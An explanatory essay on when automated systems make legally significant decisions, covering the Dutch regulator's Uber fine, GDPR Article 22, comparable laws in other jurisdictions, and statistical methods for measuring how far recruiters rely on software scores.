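Uber disputes part of this. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says people reviewed accounts before any permanent deactivation and drivers could challenge suspensions. Records of who reviewed each account should help to settle the factual dispute about permanent deactivations. Uber's software imposed temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Uber's reported defence of these suspensions is mainly that they were usually brief.

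Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, would be misleading. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the AP has not published a total. The GDPR ties the maximum fine to a company's size, not to the number of people affected. Uber's worldwide turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum was €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that.

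Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Automatic measures that a person reviews later

If the Uber decision stands, its treatment of temporary deactivations will matter to the many other organisations that automatically block an account or hold a payment and have somebody review it afterwards. They may regard the review as the human decision and the block as only a precaution. The AP treated the block itself as a decision. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*).

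The Amsterdam District Court took a different view of the same kind of measure in 2021. According to Mike, it declined to apply Article 22 to Uber's temporary suspensions for suspected fraud because Uber could reverse them, and it looked for effects that were "impactful, long-term or lasting". The WP251 guidelines support the AP on this point. They treat a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of a significant effect, but a decision can also qualify by significantly affecting a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices. A driver with a car loan who can't work for a week would probably meet that test, but one blocked for ten minutes probably wouldn't. The courts that hear Uber's appeal may have to decide where to draw the line between these cases.

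The AP has applied the same idea about timing to government. In advice on automated decisions and risk selection, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that authorities may use software to select people for closer examination without a specific law, provided a person then meaningfully assesses each case before it has consequences for anyone. In an August 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the AP urged the Dutch tax authority to draw up a plan for testing its selection tools against Article 22 and other rules. The tax authority aimed to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by the end of 2026.

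It is hard to decide when the consequences begin. If software selects someone for a tax audit, they may spend days collecting receipts before an inspector finds nothing wrong. The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt has questioned how the AP's conditions fit with Article 22, and two members of the Dutch government, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), answered parliamentary questions about her article. If an investigation is itself a burden, a person should look at the case before the investigation starts, not only before the authority imposes a penalty.

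Waiting for a person can also do harm. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged driver is really cheating, *F* the loss that a cheating driver causes per hour, and *I* the income that an innocent driver loses per hour of suspension. An immediate block does less harm than waiting for a review if:

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*I*

Suppose the software is right about 60 per cent of the drivers it flags. If a cheating driver costs passengers €5 an hour in detours and an innocent driver who is blocked loses €20 an hour, blocking first prevents an average of €3 of harm per flagged driver per hour and causes €8. If the flag means that a thief has taken over the account and is causing losses of €200 an hour, blocking first prevents €120 and still causes only €8. An automatic block is much easier to defend in the second case. The calculation doesn't include refunds the company could later give passengers for detours.

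Article 22 can allow urgent blocks through its exceptions. A bank that freezes a card at three in the morning could argue that the freeze is necessary for its contract with the customer, or that a law authorises it. A later human review would then be one of the safeguards that the exception requires. That review does not take the freeze outside the article, though a person's examination of the case before the freeze might have done so.

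The hypothetical employer could try something similar by having its filter mark the 800 applications "on hold" instead of "rejected", with the recruiter reviewing any of them on request. But if she fills all 50 posts while they are on hold, the effect is the same as a rejection. By the AP's reasoning, a person should look at each application before the posts are filled.

### Can many small steps add up to one decision?

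A single suspension is easy to identify, but software can also reduce someone's income gradually. Mike's proposal to add automated steps together would cover such cases and stop an organisation from avoiding Article 22 by splitting one serious decision into many minor ones.

Suppose a delivery app adjusts a courier's ranking 12 times in a year, and each adjustment cuts her expected income by 3 per cent. After *n* adjustments, her income is this fraction of its original level:

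(1 − 0.03)<sup>*n*</sup>

After 12 successive losses of 3 per cent, she earns 69 per cent of what she did before. One such loss may be too small for Article 22 to apply, but the combined loss of 31 per cent is surely large enough.

Suppose another app fills 200 shifts by choosing at random between two couriers each time. Each courier misses about 100 shifts in total, but missing one doesn't reduce their chance of getting the next. The number of automated steps therefore matters less than whether one step worsens a person's position in later steps. This fits Mike's distinction between failing to get one opportunity and losing standing within a system. It fits less well with another of Mike's suggestions, that a court might apply Article 22 to individually harmless allocations if a driver could prove the total harm over time.

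Mike cites rulings on platform work to support adding steps together, but they are weaker evidence for this than they first appear. Italy's regulator applied Article 22 to Deliveroo because the company's ranking of riders determined who could book the busiest delivery slots. That ranking could count as a decision by itself, without adding up the slots riders missed. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court objected to automatic fines for poor performance at Ola, a competitor of Uber. Mike emphasises the cumulative effect of modest fines on drivers' livelihoods, but the court also regarded the fines as sanctions that altered drivers' contractual rights, and even one fine does that. The same court refused to apply Article 22 to Uber's allocation of rides, although Uber's software allocates them continuously. Mike attributes this to a lack of evidence of long-term harm. That may be right, but the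 argument for adding steps together could have succeeded in this case and did not.

AMAS does not settle the matter either. Mike treats it as confirming that a classification can have significant effects over time, by leaving a lasting record and reducing access to support. Those effects are plausible, but the court relied on a statutory public interest, and that reasoning neither confirms nor refutes them.

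Another difficulty for the argument is that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation must comply with it before acting. In the example, the courier has lost 9 per cent of her income after three adjustments and 17 per cent after six. A court could find that the year's adjustments together had a significant effect, but the company would have had trouble knowing which one first needed an exception.

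Mike suggests that a company's impact assessment should cover the effects of its system over time, and that the company can set a level of impact at which a person has to step in. If the delivery app set that level at a 15 per cent loss of income, somebody would have to review the sixth adjustment before it took effect. The reviewer would also need to see the previous five, because the sixth would look harmless alone.

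With that addition, the argument is a reasonable extension of the law to systems in which each step feeds into the next. Courts have not yet adopted it as a general rule. It would help most where several tools each slightly reduce a person's chances and none is decisive, as may have happened to candidate 170.

### Recruitment

Recruitment is likely to bring more of these questions to regulators. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (February 2026) reports that employers and applicants are using much more AI in hiring. Employers' uses range from drafting job adverts to video interviews conducted by virtual recruiters.

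Applicants' use of AI may also weaken the human review. The AP's 2025 draft gives the writing in a cover letter as an example of something that generally needs a human perspective. A recruiter learns less from good writing if a language model may have produced it, so she may rely on the score instead. AI also makes applying quicker. The hypothetical recruiter spends about 33 hours on her 200 files. If 2,000 people applied instead of 1,000 and she had no more time, the filter could reject 1,800, or pass 400 and leave her five minutes for each.

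## How other laws locate the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer that wants to avoid the rule will argue about what its recruiter does. Some laws elsewhere also depend on what the human reviewer does, while others depend on how much the software's output matters or what the software is for. Suppose the hypothetical employer used the same filter, score and summary under each of these laws.

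### Laws that depend on the reviewer

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK Parliament put this test in the statute, whereas European regulators had to infer a similar one from the word "solely". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. The employer's case that the recruiter was meaningfully involved therefore weakens the more closely the recruiter follows the machine score.

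The new articles do not specify which step of a staged process is the decision. Under the ICO's older test, the decision is the step that determines the effect on the person, so the filter would still count.

The consequences are milder than in the EU. A British employer may run the filter without first finding an exception, but it must tell applicants about such decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the filter uses sensitive data, for example by deducting points for a career gap that the applicant has explained by an illness. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. A rule that ten minutes with a file is enough would give employers certainty, but it would also let them limit their reviews to ten minutes.

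California's privacy rules cover technology that uses personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". The rules define "substantially replace" as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, so the second half of the phrase adds less than it seems to. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

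California's rules cover the filter, but they don't cover the score as long as the recruiter meets the three conditions, even if the score influences her as much as Jonas's wrong score did. An earlier draft would have covered such a score because it also included technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. California's privacy regulator dropped that wording after businesses objected.

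The second condition requires the recruiter to analyse the other relevant information in Lena's application. If the recruiter reads only her summary, the employer would have trouble showing human involvement as the rules define it, even though a human made the choice.

Rijo reports that the duties apply from 1 January 2027. They include telling people before using the technology, explaining how it worked in their case, and often letting them opt out. Employers can refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool if they use the tool only to assess how well someone would do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant whom the tool misjudges may therefore have no way to avoid it.

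A second set of California rules, on employment discrimination, uses a wider definition. Since October 2025, the rules have covered computational processes that make an employment decision or "facilitate" a human one, which includes Jonas's score whatever the recruiter does with it. The rules forbid discrimination but do not entitle every applicant to have a person read their application, so Jonas could use them only if the error was connected to something like his age or race.

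### Laws that depend on the output

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that make a consequential decision, such as one about a job, or are a "substantial factor" in making it. To be a substantial factor, an output had to assist in making the decision and be *capable* of altering the outcome, which is a lower threshold than the heavy influence the phrase suggests.

The Act would have covered Jonas's score of 31, because the score can alter the outcome even if the recruiter hires him anyway. The definition also included content about a person that someone uses as a basis for the decision, which fits the summary well. Binns and Veale ask whether possible or realised effects count. Under the Colorado Act, possible effects were enough, so the employer would have known before running its software that the Act applied.

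The Act was so broad that companies would have had to manage risks, assess impacts and offer appeals even for tools that only sometimes affected a result. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. Its successor, due to apply from January 2027, covers technology that materially influences a decision. This still includes scores that a human reviews, but companies have more room to argue that a particular output made little difference.

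Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including systems that follow fixed rules. It binds federal departments, so it would not apply to a private employer. A department that used the same software to hire would have to assess the system's impact and publish the results, and it would have more duties if the impact were higher. At the two highest of the four impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

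All three outputs assist the recruiter's judgement in the ordinary sense of "assist". An officer who decides from a summary is getting help from it, even if a department disputes this by describing the software as a way of displaying information, as the immigration department does with Chinook.

From 10 December 2026, an organisation in Australia must describe its use of a computer program in its privacy policy if the program uses personal information to make a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The duty covers only decisions that could reasonably be expected to affect someone's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse. It therefore applies in the same way to Maya, whom the filter rejected, and Jonas, whom it passed.

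The filter is plainly covered, and so is a score that the recruiter uses to compare candidates. The summary is a harder case. It relates directly to the decision if she reads nothing else, but it might not be substantial enough if she uses it only to find her way around the application.

The privacy policy must list the kinds of information and decisions involved, so Maya can learn that the employer uses software to screen applicants. She does not learn that the software rejected her or why, and the duty gives her no right to have anyone review the rejection. A legislature can more easily apply a duty broadly when it requires only a few paragraphs in a privacy policy.

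### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act starts from a system's purpose. Annex III lists uses that make a system "high-risk", including analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. These uses cover the filter and the score, however much the recruiter relies on them.

The Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It would therefore cover a filter that learned from past hires to predict suitability but not, as Hildebrandt warned, one that checks for a degree and three years' experience, even though Maya loses the same chance either way.

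Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list if they do not pose a significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The exempt uses include narrow procedural tasks and tasks that prepare for an assessment. The Act's recitals mention software that indexes files or translates documents. But a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk. Scoring applicants for suitability is profiling, so the employer cannot claim the exemption by describing the score as preparation.

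The summary is harder to classify. "Not employed March 2023 to May 2024" selects a fact from Lena's application, while "reliable, but with a worrying gap" evaluates her, which is much closer to profiling. The first statement could qualify as preparation, even though Lena may lose the job because it leaves out her father's illness. The exemption therefore works best for tasks like translation, where the recruiter still receives the whole application, and worst for tasks that determine what the recruiter gets to read. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasons, which a regulator can at least test.

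Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Employers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But for hiring software, these rules don't require a person to read every application. An employer could have someone monitor the filter's error rates and pause it when they rise, without anyone reading the 800 applications.

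Article 86 helps applicants more directly. A person can ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the article omits the word "solely", Jonas could ask about his score even though a recruiter made the choice. This partly fills the gap left by SCHUFA, which may not cover scores that stay within one organisation. Article 86 does not entitle Jonas to a new decision, but he could use the explanation to show that the software had misread his dates.

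### What adding a reviewer changes

The table shows how each wording would apply to the employer's software. The Colorado entry uses the 2024 test, and the Canada entry is written as if the employer were a federal department.

| Rule | Filter | Score | Summary | Can human review take it outside the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered if each rejection is a decision | Covered if the outcome draws strongly on it; less certain within one organisation | Probably not covered | Yes, if the review is real |
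| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Covered if each rejection is a decision | Covered if the review is not meaningful | Not covered by itself | Yes, if the review is meaningful |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Covered unless the reviewer meets three conditions | Arguably covered if she reads nothing else | Yes, if she meets the conditions |
| Colorado, 2024 test | Covered if it is AI | Covered | Covered if it is a basis for the decision | No |
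| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | No |
| Australia's disclosure duty | Covered | Covered if closely tied to the decision | Depends on how she uses it | No |
| EU AI Act | Covered unless it only follows human-written rules | Covered | May be exempt as preparation | No |

Suppose the employer hires someone to click "confirm" on each of the 800 rejections. At two seconds each, this would take 27 minutes, whereas reading the applications at ten minutes each would take 133 hours. The clicking would not change whether the rules in Colorado, Canada and Australia, or those in the AI Act, apply.

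In theory, a nominal reviewer would make no difference under the first three rules either, since each requires more than a signature. In practice, these are the rules an employer could escape by using one, because applicants cannot see what the reviewer did and few will go to court to find out. California's conditions are more precise, but an employer can document two of them, knowledge and authority, with a training certificate and a job description. Only the remaining condition, analysis, depends on what the reviewer did with a particular file.

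The wordings in the lower half of the table have a different weakness, which is that an employer can argue that an output did not matter enough or that the software only prepared the file. A reviewer's statement that she always makes up her own mind would support that argument, though she may be sincerely mistaken.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus consists of two proposals. The one amending the AI Act is already law, while the one amending the GDPR and other laws is still under negotiation.

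Governments and Parliament quickly agreed on the AI part. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May 2026, a week after the institutions' informal talks. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, identifies the resulting law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July. The regulation delays the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under EU safety law to August 2028. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

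The employer can therefore use its filter and score in the EU for 16 months longer than originally planned without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Article 86 refers to the same systems, so Jonas is unlikely to get much use out of it before December 2027. Until then, Article 22 matters more than it would have without the delay.

The Commission's GDPR proposal would replace the right in Article 22, and its three exceptions, with a rule that a decision "may be" based solely on automated processing, but only in those same three situations. EDRi describes this as a change from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban.

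If the three situations stayed the same, the change of grammar would matter mainly in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. But the Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception by letting an automated decision count as "necessary" even if a human could have made it.

The Council, which represents the member states, resisted the first change more than the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council's revised draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the opening words about a right but kept the looser contract exception, subject to the duty to prefer the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

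That gives "necessary" an odd meaning. Whether something is necessary normally depends on the alternatives, and the obvious alternative to a hiring filter is a person reading the applications. If that alternative no longer counts against the employer, necessity depends mainly on how the filter compares with other automated filters. An employer with two equally accurate filters would have to use the one that reads only the application form, not the one that also searches applicants' social media. The employer might still have to show that it needed some selection step to enter into an employment contract, but that is easy with 1,000 applicants and 50 posts.

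None of these changes would settle where the decision is made. The May draft defines neither "decision" nor "solely", so the employer could still argue that its filter only prepares the recruiter's choice. But it would have less reason to, because it could admit that the filter decides, rely on the contract exception, and give the 800 the safeguards that Article 22 requires, including human intervention on request. If 5 per cent of them asked, the recruiter would have 40 extra applications to read, which would take under seven hours.

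I would expect critics and supporters to draw opposite conclusions from that figure.

 

Supporters prefer an honest automated process with a working appeal to a reviewer who clicks "confirm". The Commission also cites legal certainty and, according to Rijo, estimates that the whole package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Critics take the seven hours as evidence that few people use a right they have to invoke, and Maya may not know that software rejected her.

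The May draft partly protects her ability to find out how her data is used. It would exempt some organisations from telling people this, but not if they make automated decisions under Article 22, and its recitals rule out the exemption for employment. That protection again depends on whether the filter's output counts as a decision.

Some supporters of reform think the Council has spoiled it. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the legal scholar Barczentewicz complains that the Council is trimming the legal text, expanding the recitals and leaving more to the regulators whose strict readings caused the problem. The law firm Noerr reports in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that the Commission itself is worried about simplification and legal certainty. In *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, a Council of the EU note of 11 June 2026, the presidency defended its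 approach by arguing that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core concepts. The note also recorded many governments' complaint that the Commission had provided no impact assessment, and it left the May wording on Article 22 unchanged.

Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors failed to agree on the whole package on 7 October but succeeded two weeks later. Parliament has yet to take a position and has more than 1,000 amendments to consider. The privacy group noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, is surprised that the Council is defending core protections while Parliament may be more willing to reduce them. The final wording of Article 22 could therefore be closer to the Commission's proposal than to the Council's drafts.

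### Fettering and delegation

Much older rules apply to public authorities. When a statute gives an official discretion, courts in Britain and other common-law countries require that official to exercise it. The official may not fetter the discretion with a rigid rule or hand it to someone else without legal authority.

These rules do not normally help applicants for a private job. Suppose instead that a ministry has 50 training grants and 1,000 applicants, and that a statute lets the minister give one to anyone suitable. The ministry uses the employer's software, including the filter with its 60-point threshold.

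The leading British case on fettering also concerned a threshold. The Board of Trade could give grants for industrial equipment, but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may develop a policy precise enough to amount to a rule, as long as it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

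The ministry may therefore use a threshold, but it may not have a program issue final refusals to the 800 with no possibility of an exception. An applicant with 58 points and an unusual career needs a way to reach an official who can depart from the threshold. A court can check whether that way exists without deciding whether the filter made "the decision" or whether the whole process was solely automated. The rule therefore applies directly to an early stage, because the court examines what that stage left the official free to do.

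This also limits what the rule can achieve. The ministry only has to keep an open mind about applicants who come forward, and does not have to read all 800 applications. Applicants who are unaware of the threshold will not know what to say against it.

The rule against handing over a discretion fits the score better. In *Lavender*, another English case from 1970, a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An official who refuses every applicant with a low score, whatever the file contains, is in a similar position, because somebody else's judgement about what makes a good applicant replaces the official's. The comparison is not exact, since software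 has no views of its own and the ministry chose to use it.

Evidence of what officials did would matter here as well. The Home Office required visa officers to get a manager's approval to go against a red rating. That rule looks like a fetter on their discretion, but officers still approved so many red-rated applications that they had plainly not left the choice to the tool.

Legislators can remove the objection to delegation by authorising computers to decide. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 does so for many benefit decisions, provided an official is responsible for the computer. Where a statute fixes exactly who qualifies and for how much, officials may also have no discretion to fetter.

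Courts may not recognise an automated output as a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter, generated from a template, which indicated that paying about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. The tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision on the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The third judge dissented, warning that automation was challenging the expectation that every decision involves human thought.

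The majority's reasoning worked against a man who wanted to rely on a computer's output, but it could help someone whom a computer refused, because an official who has not yet decided still has a duty to do so. An applicant for one of the ministry's grants could ask the court to order a real decision, although the order would help less once all 50 grants have been awarded.

A reviewer in name only would not protect the ministry if the applicant could prove that the reviewer had not really made the decision. In *Lavender*, the minister with the power to decide issued the refusal, but the court quashed it because he had in effect left the decision to someone else.

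## Measuring where the decision is made, and moving it

An applicant who argues that an official left the decision to someone else has to prove it, and a signed file rarely helps them do so. An organisation can learn much more about its own process than an applicant can. The hypothetical employer could measure how much scores influence its recruiters, how many of the software's mistakes they correct, and how many suitable people the filter rejects.

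### Swapping the scores

In an earlier example, the recruiter hired 48 of 100 applicants with high scores and 2 of 100 with low ones. Either she relied on the scores or the low scorers were weaker applicants. To find out which, the employer can change the score and keep the application the same.

It takes 20 old applications, changes the names, and makes two copies of each, one with a score of 31 and one with a score of 78. Ten recruiters read all 20, and a computer picks at random which five of them get the low-score copy of each application. That gives 100 readings with a low score and 100 with a high one. Suppose the recruiters refuse 82 per cent of the low-score copies and 24 per cent of the high-score copies. The influence of the score is the difference:

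82% − 24% = 58 percentage points

The quality of the applications can't explain this gap, because both groups contain the same applications. Chance could account for a little of it. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 47 to 69 points, and is somewhat wider if individual recruiters are consistently strict or lenient.

If no recruiter reacts to a score by doing the opposite of what it suggests, the result also measures foreclosure. Whatever the score, recruiters would refuse 24 per cent of applications and put 18 per cent forward. For the other 58 per cent, the score is the decision point, even though a recruiter signs every result.

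A third set of copies with no score would show whether low or high scores affect recruiters' decisions more. If recruiters refuse 40 per cent of those copies, a low score raises the refusal rate by 42 percentage points and a high score lowers it by 16.

A large influence is not necessarily bad, since an accurate score ought to change some decisions. The measured influence also depends on the test. Scores of 31 and 78 will move recruiters further than scores of 55 and 60, and recruiters are easier to sway on borderline applications than on obvious ones. Recruiters who know they are taking a test may also read more carefully than usual.

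Testing live applications would avoid that last problem, but giving a real applicant a falsely low score would be unfair. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this unfairness at a selective American university by building two models of similar accuracy. Each predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models disagreed on 14,305 of 19,545 applicants, and admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. When officers saw the higher score, the applicant's chance of admission was 0.42 points higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

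This is encouraging, but the swap was mild, because the two scores usually differed by only a step or two. The officers also used the score mainly to decide which files deserved early attention. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have ignored the scores altogether or just disregarded small differences. The data also can't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter, since only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in.

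A single test can also miss how reviewers change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision tools and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They separate the immediate effect of first using a tool from the habituation effect of repeated use. If the score's influence rose from 20 points in a recruiter's first week to 58 points six months later, habituation would account for the 38-point increase.

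Most score swaps randomise case by case, which can distort the result because a recruiter who has just seen several absurd scores may distrust the next one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticises earlier experiments on similar grounds. Wang and Baiocchi would randomise the reviewers instead, so that some always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Those who stop would show whether using the tool had weakened or improved their own judgement. This needs more reviewers than most employers have, but even a small employer can repeat its score swap after six months.

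### Reading an override rate

The *override rate* is the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the automated output. It is easy to calculate from ordinary records. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, says organisations should log each override and the reasons for it.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers override 2 per cent. In 1,000 cases there are 100 errors and 20 overrides. Even if every override corrects an error, 80 errors remain. For an error rate *e* and an override rate *o* no higher than *e*:

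share of errors that survive ≥ 1 − *o*/*e*

So at least 80 per cent of the machine's errors remain after review. The true figure could be higher, because reviewers also change correct outputs. If ten of the 20 overrides correct an error and ten introduce one, 100 cases end up wrong, as many as without any review.

A low override rate alone doesn't show that people are missing the machine's mistakes, though. If the machine were wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, the same 20 overrides could have corrected every mistake. Polish job-centre clerks changed 0.58 per cent of their program's profiles. If 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, at least 88 per cent of the mistakes went uncorrected, but if only 0.5 per cent were wrong, the clerks could have corrected them all.

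According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

The override rate also depends on which cases are counted. If the recruiter goes against the score for 20 of her 200 applicants, her override rate is 10 per cent. The rate is 2 per cent if the total includes the other 800 applicants the software assessed, whom it filtered out without giving her an opportunity to override it.

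To interpret an override rate, the employer needs an estimate of the software's error rate. It can ask a second person to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision. The sample must include cases in which the recruiter agreed with the software, because these include the errors the recruiter didn't correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing agreements.

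The employer can also plant errors. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. If the employer plants 50 wrong scores and recruiters correct 15, they catch 30 per cent of such errors. Half the planted scores should be too high and half too low, because reviewers may catch one kind better than the other. The errors should also be as subtle as real ones. A score of 5 for an outstanding candidate is much easier to notice than a score of 52 that should be 66.

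### Reading some of the rejected applications

Neither of these tests covers the 800 applicants whom the filter rejected. To estimate how many of them were suitable, the employer can draw 50 of their applications at random and mix them with 50 that passed. A recruiter then judges all 100 without knowing the scores or which ones the filter had rejected. If she knew the filter had rejected an application, she might look for the reason.

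Suppose she finds two suitable people among the 50. That is 4 per cent, which suggests 32 in the whole pile. But two is a small number to extrapolate from. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true share from the observed share *p* and the sample size *n*, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

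If the recruiter finds two suitable people in 50 rejected applications, the range is 1.1 to 13.5 per cent, or about 9 to 108 of the 800. The filter may be rejecting a handful of suitable people or more than the employer has posts for. If she reads 400 rejected applications and finds 16 suitable people, the estimate is still 32, but the range narrows to about 20 to 51. It narrows further, to about 23 to 45, if the calculation accounts for her having read half of the 800.

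At ten minutes each, 50 applications take just over eight hours to read. Reading 400 takes 67 hours, twice as long as she spends on the 200 that pass. A small sample is better for detecting a disastrous filter than for confirming that a filter is good, because even if she found nobody suitable among the 50, there could still be around 50 suitable people in the pile.

Her mistakes can inflate the estimate. If she wrongly approves one unsuitable application in 50, one of her two finds is probably a mistake, which would make the estimate of 32 twice what it should be. Having a second person read each find would help catch these mistakes. Even then, "suitable" only means that a recruiter liked the application. To learn whether these people would do the job well, the employer would have to hire some of them.

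### Five changes to the process

If the measurements show that the software decides too many cases, the employer can change when the recruiter sees its output, which applicants she sees, or how hard it is for her to disagree with it.

In one design, the recruiter reads Jonas's application and records her own rating of 70 before the software shows its score of 31. The gap gives her a reason to check his employment dates. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that forcing people to decide first reduces overreliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. An employer that chooses software by asking recruiters what they like may therefore choose a design that protects less against overreliance.

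Recording both ratings also lets the employer measure the score's influence in everyday work. If the recruiter lowers Jonas's rating from 70 to 58 after seeing the software's score of 31, she has moved 12 of the 39 points towards it, which gives the score a weight of about 0.3. But her first rating is independent only if she has read the application itself, because a machine-written summary with the same wrong dates would already have influenced her.

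People and software can also assess different things. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a delivery company where an algorithm selects complaints by the customer's rating, and a person judges whether those same complaints are specific and serious. The company decides only once it has both assessments.

**Some applications could bypass the filter.** If the employer added 40 randomly chosen rejected applications to the recruiter's pile in every hiring round, she would have read 400 of them after ten rounds, enough to narrow the estimate considerably. Any of these applicants she hired would also provide evidence about people the filter rejects, which the employer's records otherwise lack. The direct benefit to applicants would be small, because if 4 per cent of rejected applications are suitable, 40 would include only one or two suitable people.

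**The employer can let rejected applicants ask for a review by a person.** Forty applicants who ask for a review may include more suitable people than 40 chosen at random, because some will know what the filter got wrong. But Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to request review burdens people whom the decision has already harmed. Many lack the knowledge or means to use it. The employer can reduce that burden by saying in the rejection letter that software rejected the applicant, giving the reason, and offering a review before the posts are filled.

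Passing every candidate to a recruiter may not achieve much. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, the ICO found that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the regulator often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' responses. In its example, a manager trained to review everyone concentrates on candidates rated green and glances at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, and says human involvement must reach every candidate if an employer wants to rely on it as a safeguard.

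Both *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and *Unequal Uncertainty* recommend **requiring reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing** with a score. This removes the extra effort of overriding the score, but not the extra blame. In the earlier calculation, a recruiter facing both would override the score only if she was more than 88 per cent sure that it was wrong. Equal paperwork would lower that threshold to 80 per cent. To address the blame, the employer would also have to tell recruiters that it will not blame them more for a reasonable override than for following a bad score.

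A recruiter who has to write reasons for 200 cases may resort to a stock phrase. The employer could instead ask for reasons in a random fifth of the cases, whether or not she agreed with the software.

**Time for review.** The ICO expects reviewers to have a manageable caseload and enough time for each task. The other changes add 1,000 minutes to the recruiter's current 2,000. Reading 40 bypassed applications and carrying out 40 requested reviews takes 800 minutes, and writing 40 sets of reasons at five minutes each takes 200. If the employer doesn't provide the extra time, she will have to take it from the 200 applications she already reads, leaving about five minutes for each.

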